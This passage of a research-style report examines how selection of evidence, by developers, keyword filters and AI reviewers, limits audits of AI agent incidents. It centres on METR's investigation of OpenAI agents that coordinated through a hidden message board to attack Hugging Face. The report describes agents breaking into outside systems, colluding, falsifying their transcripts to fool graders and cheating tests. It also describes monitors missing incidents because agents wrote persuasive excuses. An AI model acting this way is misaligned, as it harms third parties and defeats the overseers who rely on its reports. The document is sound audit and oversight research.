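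The approach in the five-product example doesn't work for rare failures. It depends on proof being scarce when the claim is false, but clean runs are plentiful even when the system sometimes fails. A developer with 100 bad runs in 100,000 still has 99,900 clean ones, and can satisfy almost any request that leaves it some choice.

Suppose the developer claims there are no bad runs, and the auditor can read 300. To pass a perfectly clean log, the auditor must be willing to accept at least one set of 300 clean runs. Each further set the auditor would accept gives the developer another way to avoid showing bad runs. The best rule is therefore to name 300 particular runs, which means the auditor chooses the sample. If the bad runs could be anywhere in the log, all 300 will be clean 74% of the time, the same as for a random draw.

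Evidence chosen by the developer works much better when the claim is that something exists. One genuine transcript can prove that a monitoring system has caught a real attack, and an auditor sampling at random might never find it.

### When the auditor chooses what to verify

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a speaker whose claim depends on two aspects. The speaker talks first and can say anything about them. The listener then chooses at most one to check.

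In the 2006 model, the speaker picks the evidence, and the listener gains nothing by using a lottery to decide whether to be persuaded. In the 2004 model, the listener picks what to check and often does best to choose at random. If the speaker knew which aspect the listener would check, they could lie freely about the other. Because the speaker doesn't know, their claims about both aspects give the listener some information, even though the listener verifies only one.

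For logs, this suggests making the developer label every run as clean or bad before the auditor draws any. If the developer knowingly labels 100 bad runs as clean, a random check of 300 runs has a 26% chance of including at least one of them. A plain random sample has the same chance of finding a bad run, but with labels, finding one also proves that the developer made a false statement. A check with a 26% chance of detection provides weak evidence about the log, but it may be enough to deter a lie. If the developer cares only about expected gains and losses, lying is no longer worthwhile once the penalty is nearly three times the gain.

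Rare failures are a problem here too. With only five mislabelled runs, the chance of finding one falls to 1.5%, and the penalty would have to be about 66 times the gain. A penalty also doesn't help if the developer doesn't know the runs are bad.

### Whether the best of many beats a random few

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that evidence picked by the party under review can sometimes be more informative than a random sample. For example, an examiner may learn more about a student who picks their favourite questions from a longer list than about one who answers questions drawn at random.

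An evaluator might receive a random sample of results, or a sample of the same size that contains only the highest results from a larger batch. In the simplest version, each result is the true value plus random noise, and the evaluator knows the size of the batch and the distribution of the noise. The evaluator can therefore estimate how much the selection raises the results and subtract that amount. The remaining question is whether the chosen results vary more or less than random ones.

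With normal (bell-shaped) noise, the best of several draws varies less than a single random draw. The best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the truth, but once the evaluator subtracts that, the remaining error has a standard deviation of only about 0.59, compared with 1 for a single draw. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, the standard deviation for the best of ten is about 1.24, so selection makes the estimate less precise. The Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, falls between the two. Selecting the best of k Gumbel draws shifts the distribution up by log k and changes nothing else, so once the evaluator subtracts log k, the estimate is exactly as precise as one from a single random draw.

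The general condition concerns the reverse hazard rate, which is the density at a given value divided by the probability of a result at or below it. In the version with added noise, selection always helps if the logarithm of this rate is concave in the noise, as it is for normal noise. Roughly, the noise's upper tail must be thinner than a Gumbel distribution's.

A 2018 working version adds that an evaluator may want to tolerate selection because it encourages a researcher to gather more data. An evaluator who starts out strongly inclined to reject can gain from selection even without realising it took place, because the extra correct acceptances can outweigh the extra mistaken ones.

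I would be wary of applying any of this to a developer's choice of logs. In the basic model, the evaluator knows the batch size, and the working version finds that uncertainty about that size tends to do harm. The paper also notes that yes-or-no noise violates its condition, and many audits label runs only as clean or bad.

Severity scores from 0 to 100 would fit the model better, but they wouldn't solve a harder problem, which is that an auditor may learn little about an agent's worst runs from its best ones. When results are a true value plus noise, a worse true value lowers them all together, so the best results carry some information about the worst. But an AI agent may behave perfectly in 99.9% of runs and disastrously in the rest. If the disasters became twice as common or twice as serious, its best 300 runs would look the same.

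### Persuasion by anecdote

Many people will see only one or two transcripts from any investigation, usually in a news story or a company's blog post. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models a sender who has many true anecdotes and passes on just one. Each anecdote equals the truth plus noise. The sender wants the receiver to be well informed but also to lean toward a particular view, and the receiver knows this.

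The receiver also knows how many anecdotes the sender has, so they can correct for the slant and are not misled on average. The sender can't gain by being more restrained than the receiver expects, because the receiver would subtract the usual slant anyway. A sender with many anecdotes very probably has one that is almost exactly right, but even a small difference in preferences can lead them to send an extreme one instead. Extreme anecdotes are often much less precise, which leaves both sides worse off.

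How much they lose depends on the noise. With normal noise, a receiver does better to ask a sufficiently well-informed expert, however biased, than a like-minded friend who knows less. With Laplace noise, which has fatter tails, an expert with a strong enough bias is worse than a friend with only two anecdotes. The expert's extreme anecdote has a variance of about 1.6 around its expected value, even if the expert has an enormous number of anecdotes. If the friend knows the truth and sends whichever of their two anecdotes is closer to it, the variance is 0.5.

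If the sender can commit to a selection rule before seeing the anecdotes, it instead picks the rule that gives the receiver the most precise information. For common kinds of noise and a large supply of anecdotes, that means sending the most representative one. The sender ends up at least as well off as it would be without the commitment. A developer could make a similar commitment by announcing that it will publish, for example, three randomly drawn transcripts from every investigation, as long as outsiders could check whether it did.

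Commitment is less reassuring if the company also designs the test. In a standard example from economics, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result truthfully. If the prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones, the judge will convict 60% of defendants, despite knowing how the investigation works. Similarly, an auditor would still need to ask what a developer's own tests could have found, even if the developer publishes every result.

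## What changed when OpenAI gave investigators a fuller set of transcripts?

Outsiders seldom learn how much a company's choice of records misled them, because they seldom see the rest. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an exception, because OpenAI first selected the transcripts itself and then provided a much fuller set about two weeks later.

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that were supposed to work alone found they could leave each other notes in Artifactory, the internal store they installed software from. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging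 Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the activity, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the rest.

### Three visits

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, arrived at OpenAI's offices on the evening of July 29, expecting to work there for two days. According to METR, OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts that it had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more and received another 200 or so transcripts, also selected by OpenAI, and a full copy of the board's messages, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they were unsure how OpenAI had assembled the datasets and what was missing.

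On August 3, METR sent OpenAI a detailed but optional request for broader data. METR was willing to proceed with the 285 or so transcripts it had, as long as the report clearly described their limitations. OpenAI chose that option, explaining that it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything METR wanted. OpenAI invited the METR team back on August 5 and 6 to ask about the existing datasets and continue the analysis.

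During the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had found the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address, the vulnerabilities involved or the board's location. But a later search for the board's location alone matched 1,196 transcripts, so either the first search covered fewer logs or OpenAI narrowed the results in some other way.

The investigators also tested how complete the 285 transcripts were. In the draft they sent on August 7, they concluded that the transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. On August 12, OpenAI replied with results from its own, larger version of the test, which agreed with theirs, and invited them back to see a more complete set. METR listed what it would need to verify that the new set was complete, and OpenAI agreed to provide most of it.

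For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI searched the two models' ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to July 13 for the board's location. METR had proposed a similar search. The search matched 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding the earlier set brought the total to about 1,300, so roughly 100 of the transcripts OpenAI originally picked did not match the search.

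On August 3, OpenAI was ready to go ahead with the 285 transcripts and a warning about their limits. METR does not claim that its test changed the company's mind, but the timing suggests that it helped. Readers are less likely to ignore a statement that most of the relevant activity is missing than a general warning about incomplete data.

### How the investigators measured what was missing

The test compared the board with the transcripts. An agent, or a script an agent had set up, wrote each message on the board. If the investigators draw messages at random and look for each message's author in their transcripts, the share they find estimates the transcripts' coverage.

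On the second visit, METR drew 100 messages, excluding files, and found 15 related to the attack, but could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more closely and traced six. OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of those. Because OpenAI had probably missed a few, METR estimates the overall figure at roughly 30%. On the third visit, METR drew 100 messages of all kinds and traced 99 to an agent in the enlarged set.

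| Transcripts | Messages tested | Who traced them | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | 15 about the attack | METR | 3 (20%) | 4% to 48% |
| About 285 | The same 15 | OpenAI | 6 (40%) | 16% to 68% |
| About 285 | About 300 about the attack | OpenAI | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300 | 100 of all kinds | METR | 99 traced to an agent | 95% to 100% |
| About 1,300 | The same 100 | METR | 93 traced to the exact action | 86% to 97% |

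The intervals account only for chance in drawing the messages, but tracing errors also affect the results. The rise from three to six came entirely from a better search, since the messages and transcripts had not changed. METR also searched more thoroughly on the third visit, instructing its AI model to try other methods whenever it failed. But better searching can explain only a small part of the rise to 99%, because OpenAI's larger test had already put the first set's coverage at about 30% at most.

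A random 285 of the final 1,300 transcripts would be expected to include the agents that wrote about 22% of the messages. OpenAI's selection did only slightly better, which is a poor result for a targeted search. But OpenAI was looking for steps in the intrusion, and an agent could carry out an important step without posting much.

The last test was also less specific to the attack. If about 15 of its 100 messages were about the attack, as in METR's first draw, coverage of attack messages could still be as low as 78% even with a perfect score on those 15. But there is no obvious reason for coverage to be lower for attack messages than for others, because the new search did not depend on whether an agent had joined the attack.

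OpenAI had searched for agents whose transcripts mentioned the board, and the test checked whether the agents that had posted there were in the results. A score of 99% therefore does not mean that the investigators had 99% of the incident. An honest search of complete logs should score close to 100%, so the result is good evidence that OpenAI ran the search properly and left out few of the agents that had posted. However, the test could not detect a missing agent that had only read the board or had communicated elsewhere. It also gave more weight to agents that posted more, so an agent that posted twice could be missing with almost no effect on the score.

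The board data also came from OpenAI. The full copy had about 20 million entries, and METR received the 1.2 million that began with the prefix agents used for messages. Most of these were fragments of files. Working with an OpenAI researcher, METR examined the entries without the prefix and found no sign of deliberate communication. OpenAI estimated that this part of Artifactory held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the system. METR thought this estimate was consistent with what it had seen but did not investigate it carefully.

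Even so, the test would be fairly hard to cheat. To hide an agent, a company would have to remove the agent's messages as well as its transcript, and other agents' transcripts might still show them reading those messages. OpenAI had also handed over the board before METR began tracing messages, so it could not easily have edited the board to suit the test. METR reported no sign that OpenAI had removed anything.

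The test also showed that an agent's transcript did not always include all of its actions. Some transcripts ended too early, and some had gaps where a technical reset had erased recent activity. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it. A sample of 100 is slightly too small to support the first estimate by itself.

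### What the fuller set added

After the second visit, the investigators understood the main types of message and had a better idea of how agents reasoned about ethics, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. Once they could match most messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could sort the messages by project and follow each project over several days. They found that one agent had organised much of the work, sending about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Until the third visit, they had thought part of this agent's name referred to a project phase.

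The estimate of 700 attackers also depended on the fuller set, since 285 transcripts could not have shown the actions of 700 agents. The fuller set made a closer look at motives possible, too. In July, The Decoder reported OpenAI's account that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly trying to learn how the test's grader worked, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

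The fuller set probably did most to strengthen conclusions that something never happened. METR searched all 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. It found between three and six that considered doing so and none that did. Searching only 285 transcripts would have left about 1,000 agents unexamined.

On the third visit, the investigators also learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so even a complete set can misrepresent what the agents did. They found falsification in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated grader. But METR could not rule out more extensive falsification that was harder to spot.

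The investigators may not have needed the fuller set to discover this. Some of the evidence was probably in the first set, since about 21 of the 96 transcripts would have been among the original 285 if they were spread evenly. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification, and METR added a search specifically for tampering on the third visit, after following up on the earlier results.

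Several other things had improved between visits. The investigators had six days in total instead of two. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text their AI models could process from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. The investigators went from searching 10 to 30 transcripts at a time on the first visit to running twelve searches across the whole set by the third. They had also checked 20 of their reconstructed times against exact times from OpenAI and had spoken in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

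The visits are therefore a poor test of the effect of selection. A better test would run the same searches with the same tools on the 285 transcripts and on the full set, then compare the conclusions. The large rise in coverage and the investigators' ability to match most messages to their authors clearly came from the new transcripts. For the other findings, the effect of the new transcripts is hard to separate from the effects of extra time, computing capacity and experience.

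A few conclusions in the final report still rest on the early data. METR writes that agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended, and that it saw none decide that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. These findings come from searches of 10 to 30 transcripts drawn at random from OpenAI's original 285. By the rule of three, even if 30 transcripts contained no agent that made that decision, up to about 10% of the 285 still could. The sample also can't provide a margin of error for transcripts outside the 285.

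### What OpenAI still decided

The fuller set was nearly complete, but only within limits OpenAI had set. The company chose June 26 as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and July 13 as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The end date is reasonable for studying that attack, and Hugging Face also reported cutting off the agents on July 13. But the transcripts left out the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, in which agents gained administrator access to a research cluster by July 19.

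METR also saw very little from the first part of the agreed period. Nearly all of its transcripts dated from July 7 or later, and only one was from before July 6, when OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory. OpenAI attested that the switch had erased the earlier message board and that METR was not missing any critical steps. But OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had preserved the old system's storage when it took that system offline on July 5. If the earlier messages survive there, another investigator could run the same coverage test on them.

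The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had proposed in July for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. Other questions in METR's proposal were out of scope, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. METR also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation.

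The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it. The investigators therefore could not re-run it from points in the transcripts, the way Anthropic did with its own models. An encrypted model still exists, though, so someone may be able to test it one day.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, except a high-level description of its scope and terms. It removed some details about how the research model was trained and how often the technical resets occurred, citing intellectual property. METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also adjusted emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

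The cap of thirty raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning also limited what readers could see. METR left out one passage about whether falsified records would fool the grader, because it was not among the thirty and METR was too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the work by METR and Redwood as an independent investigation. But according to Fortune (2026), AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the work to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage was already gone and the investigators had only days to read the records.

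In a letter to OpenAI on September 2, Congressman Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released its logs as requested. He wrote that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for public release. He also objected to the dates and asked whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorised action its models took, and how it knew.

Some commenters on an online forum also argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the same people back. One wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that air accident investigators have. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice after the first data proved inadequate.

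Platformer noted that no rule had required OpenAI to publish so much detail, and described the outside researchers' access as a further voluntary step.

METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent". It was grateful that OpenAI had brought in outsiders during its own investigation, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and responded to requests for more data. METR also had a reason to be generous in its praise, because its work depends on good relationships with developers and it acknowledged that it did not want to discourage future invitations.

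The critics are right that the scope left out much of what people most wanted to know. Their case is weaker on the transcripts from July 7 to July 13, because METR measured how much it had and published the unflattering early results alongside the final one. But the original plan would be a poor precedent, because it would have ended the investigation on July 31 with 285 transcripts and no estimate of what was missing.

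### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. The state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused the company of misleading the public about safety (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

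California's complaint against OpenAI is partly about selected evidence. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state alleges OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of the "full universe of incidents" it knew of. The company allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

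These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the basis of the case. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was working to address misaligned behaviour by its models and that the lawsuit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". If the figure of 80 is right, METR's 99 out of 100 measures how completely it saw one week of one incident among dozens.

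## What gets missed when a search or an AI model picks the transcripts?

By the end of its third visit, METR had nearly all the transcripts it wanted from OpenAI, but there were about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much for its investigators to read. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts and select a small number of passages for them to review. If the model tended to overlook some kind of event, it was missing from the evidence, much as if someone had left it out on purpose.

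### How losses multiply

A large review usually has four stages. Someone compiles the sampling frame, a quick filter such as a keyword search picks out records, an AI model reviews those records, and people read whatever the model flags. A stage's recall is the share of real cases it passes on.

Suppose a log contains 100 bad runs and each stage of selection has a recall of 90%. The frame includes 90 of the bad runs, the filter keeps 81 and the model flags 73, so 27 never reach a human reader. If the readers recognise 90% of the bad runs they see, they will report 66. If all four rates were 80%, the readers would see 51 and report 41.

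Multiplying the two stages' recall gives the overall recall only if each stage is measured on the cases that reach it. If the filter and the model would both miss the same 10 runs, they lose 10 in total, not 19. But a developer that tests its AI reviewer only on records that passed the filter will measure a recall of 90% and learn nothing about the bad runs the filter missed.

The people who read flagged records see every false alarm but none of the relevant records the filter missed, so they have a constant reason to make the filter stricter and little reason to loosen it.

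### Anthropic's missed batch

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity evaluations for anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all of these evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It published its findings on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 runs. By then, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in.

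The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access, and the batch it missed turned out to have access too. Anthropic later said it had relied on an AI-run search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That explanation does not cover why it missed this particular batch.

One possible reason is that the incidents themselves came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, about which test environments were connected to the internet. The models' instructions wrongly said there was no access. A list of connected runs based on the company's own understanding will tend to leave out the runs where that understanding is wrong. This may not be what happened here, but any sampling frame built from what a company believes about its systems carries the same risk.

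The missed batch contained an incident from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. In July, Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April, so the omission made the problem look three months more recent than it was. Anthropic had also observed that the newest of the three models involved behaved best, though it warned that the number of cases was small. From a preliminary look, Anthropic does not consider this fourth incident more severe than the others.

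There is no sign that Anthropic hid anything. It found the gap itself, published it and notified those affected. But readers of the July post could not have told an accidental gap from a deliberate one, and an auditor who asked only whether the company was truthful would have accepted an incomplete count.

Anthropic noticed the gap in August while preparing records for METR, a task that requires someone to work out which records exist. A search for incidents can seem finished once it has found some, even if no one has done this. Auditors could get some of this benefit early by asking for a list of every batch of runs before asking what the company found in them.

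### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then ran a much wider search, covering 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, subagents (agents that other agents start) and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again but nothing else of similar severity.

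This search was much better than the first, mainly because it depended less on anyone knowing which environments were connected. But it could miss other attacks, such as one on machines inside a company's own network, which might leave no public address in the transcript. The later compromise of OpenAI's research cluster was an attack of this general kind.

Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. A search that catches half of all incidents would find all four about one time in sixteen, and the odds were probably better here because Anthropic knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. All four also took place in evaluations built by the same partner, so finding them is little evidence that the search would catch other kinds of incidents.

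The size of the search also limits how readily the AI reviewer can flag transcripts. If Claude had wrongly flagged 1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had about 92,000 false alarms to read. A reviewer at this scale has to dismiss nearly everything, so it is very important to know what it dismisses by mistake.

### Transcripts that persuade the reviewer

Anthropic also tested whether its routine monitoring would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One system uses an AI model to read transcripts after the event, followed by a second filter. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, a public repository of Python packages. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this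 as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

The monitor tends to miss the runs in which the agent wrote a convincing excuse, which is worse than missing incidents at random. Anyone who studied motives using only the flagged runs would overestimate how often agents admit what they are doing.

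Hiding the reasoning from the reviewer solves only part of the problem. In another of the incidents, an internal research model broke into a third party's systems, and the monitor would probably have caught it only because the model described the harm in its reasoning. It makes sense to review each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and to read any transcript that either review flags.

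AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### What METR's AI analysts got wrong

METR delegated much of its analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of sub-agents. Together they wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but the passages were hard to interpret without a lot of context, and they had to defer substantially to the agents.

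Some of the mistakes were simple. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a figure for an early draft, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them.

Others were errors of judgment. During the attack, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had another analysis agent review the episode, and it suggested that the original write-up might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and, for all the attacking agent knew, the repository's owner might have too. METR concluded that the anecdotes it received might be too charitable about deception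 and make the agents' coordination sound more impressive than it was.

The results depended heavily on how a search was worded. According to one classifier, at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure of around 50%. The search for falsified tool calls missed the falsification by the agent that had started the message board, so METR expects that somewhat more transcripts were affected than the 96 it found.

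METR also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to it. METR noticed no specific case, but was not confident that it would have. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model, and METR worried that reading transcripts full of agents colluding might encourage the model to collude too. Spot checks work reasonably well against careless mistakes, which can turn up anywhere, but poorly against deception, which could be confined to the few passages that matter most.

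Even so, METR was probably right to use the model. METR thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but it had only six days on site. Without the model, it would realistically have left most of the transcripts unread.

### When the developer's own model does the reading

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol, and that training may have shaped what the model treats as acceptable in other agents, even though it has no known stake in OpenAI looking good. Dubois and colleagues note that AI graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. Every agent METR identified in the attack was an OpenAI model. Anthropic's large search had the same weakness, since Claude reviewed transcripts of Claude.

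The developer also controls the tool. GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards initially interfered with METR's analysis, and OpenAI had to give the investigators a way to use the model without them. A developer that wanted to obstruct an audit could hinder it considerably just by leaving such restrictions in place.

However, one of Anthropic's experiments suggests that what a reviewer sees may matter as much as who built the reviewer. The company showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the PyPI incident, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The model could apparently judge the evidence quite well when it wasn't also reading its own justifications. But whether a result came from a real system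 is a narrow factual question, and the finding may not carry over to judgments about whether an agent behaved badly.

An auditor could also repeat part of the search with an unrelated model and compare what the two select. If transcripts can't leave the developer's systems, the developer could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. That model would probably be worse at interpreting transcripts, but the comparison could still reveal a consistent slant in the original selection.

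### How accurate the tools are

Accuracy depends heavily on what the reviewer is looking for. Dubois and colleagues wanted to find runs in which an agent had refused to do a task. Their first search, for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", missed clear refusals that used other words. A scanner based on a language model then scored 0.998 out of 1 on 400 examples, on a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. But refusals are among the easiest things to find, because an agent that refuses usually says so.

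In their study of the airline customer service test, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI models a harder question, which was whether the agent or a flaw in the test had caused a task to fail. They used Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing long agent transcripts. GPT-5 found 92% of the 25 tasks that the researchers had judged faulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96%, but 34% of GPT-5's flags and 27% of Sonnet's were wrong.

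A team at Amazon had already checked the same 50 tasks by hand and found only 80% of the faults on the researchers' list. The two human teams disagreed about nine tasks, so some of the models' apparent errors may be matters of opinion.

False alarms would make up a much larger share of flags in a search for rare incidents than they did here, where half of the airline tasks were faulty. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks. At the same rates, in a log of 100,000 runs with 100 bad ones, it would flag 92 runs correctly and about 48,000 wrongly.

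For its own searches for cheating, CAISI gives each transcript to three models, along with examples of cheating, the task's score and its intended solution. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a detection if the average is at least 5. The extra information matters because, as *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports, CAISI's reviewers had struggled to tell whether an agent had succeeded, and had often mistaken legitimate solutions for cheating until they saw the intended ones.

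Human reviewers confirmed every case of successful cheating in CAISI's published results, but CAISI warns that its tool may have missed others. Checking the flagged cases shows how many are false alarms, but not how many real cases the tool missed. AISI went further and tested its monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. This gives an estimate of the miss rate, but the estimate is probably too low, because cheating that people have already noticed is likely to be easier to spot. AISI treats the monitor's counts as minimums.

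Long transcripts are a particular worry because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts, as Dubois and colleagues point out. They list the effect of transcript length on reliability as an open question. Splitting a transcript into pieces helps, but the reviewer may then lose the context that makes an action suspicious.

### Using several reviewers

An auditor who uses several reviewers has to decide how many must flag a transcript before a person reads it. Suppose three reviewers each catch 80% of bad runs and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent.

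| A person reads the run if | Bad runs caught | Good runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer flags it | 99% | 14% |
| At least two flag it | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three flag it | 51% | 0.01% |

CAISI takes a middle course by averaging its three reviewers' scores. If one reviewer is certain and gives a 10 but the other two give a 1, the average is 4 and the case doesn't count. That is reasonable for published figures about cheating, where a false accusation is harmful. In a search for a serious incident, it makes more sense for a person to read anything that even one reviewer flags confidently. CAISI recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers when developing a search, because false alarms are easier to correct than misses.

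Real reviewers don't make independent errors. In the airline study, GPT-5 and Sonnet each missed faults that the other caught, and together they found all 25. But they shared seven false alarms, when independent errors would have produced about four. The numbers are small, but they fit the worry that models trained in similar ways will make similar mistakes. METR's experience with the malicious code change is a stronger reason not to use the same model for a second opinion.

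It helps to vary the instructions and the material the reviewers see, as well as the models. Anthropic's programming agent has a separate classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and the classifier and the transcript monitor would each have covered the other's worst failure. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident that the monitor missed, but only 7% of the internal research model's actions in an incident that the monitor caught.

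### Planting known cases

An auditor can measure recall directly by planting known bad transcripts in the log and counting how many the search finds. By the rule of three, if the search finds all of 20 planted cases, it could be missing up to about 15% of similar ones. If it finds all of 60, that limit drops to about 5%.

Planted examples are useful only if they resemble real ones. Dubois and colleagues suggest artificial examples for behaviour too rare to collect, but these may be more blatant than natural ones. METR's MALT collection (2025) could supply better ones. It includes 1,676 manually reviewed runs in which models cheated, deliberately underperformed or did something similar, either unprompted or because researchers had told them to. MALT also shows how hard it is to certify a run as clean. Another 8,229 runs seemed harmless, but METR estimated that 6% of their labels were wrong,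 or about 490 runs.

Auditors also have to plant test cases before the runs for review are collected. An auditor who planted transcripts among the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed could have tested the search within those runs, but could not have discovered the missing batch. To test whether the collection is complete, someone has to create the case earlier, for example by staging an incident in an ordinary evaluation and checking whether its transcript reaches the reviewers.

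### Reading what nobody flagged

Checking a random sample of the records that a filter rejected is a good way to discover that the filter misses a whole type of case, as the search for refusals did, but not to rule out a handful of incidents in an enormous log. Anthropic's first scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If someone read 3,000 of these at random and found nothing wrong, about 472,000 of the others could still be bad.

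For problems like Anthropic's, reading a few transcripts from every batch would be more efficient. A configuration mistake can affect every run in a batch, so a few runs may be enough to show that a supposedly sealed environment was online, even if nothing bad happened in those runs. Auditors would need a full list of batches, but that is much shorter than a list of transcripts.

Other kinds of records can also reveal what transcript searches miss. On July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK institute noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the evaluation team then looked at the transcripts and found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25. The evaluation had only 122 runs, so the institute could review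 all of them with automated scans and expert reading. It found unsanctioned actions in ten.

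## What are outside evaluators shown at AI companies, and who decides?

Most outside evaluators test a new model or check a company's own account of its risks, rather than investigate an incident. Logs are only part of what the company might show them. Depth of access is the usual way to compare these arrangements, but it doesn't determine who picks the material. It ranges from querying a public model to unrestricted access to the company's systems. A company can pick everything an evaluator sees even when access is deep, while an evaluator who can only query a public model picks nearly everything.

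### Who selects at each level of access

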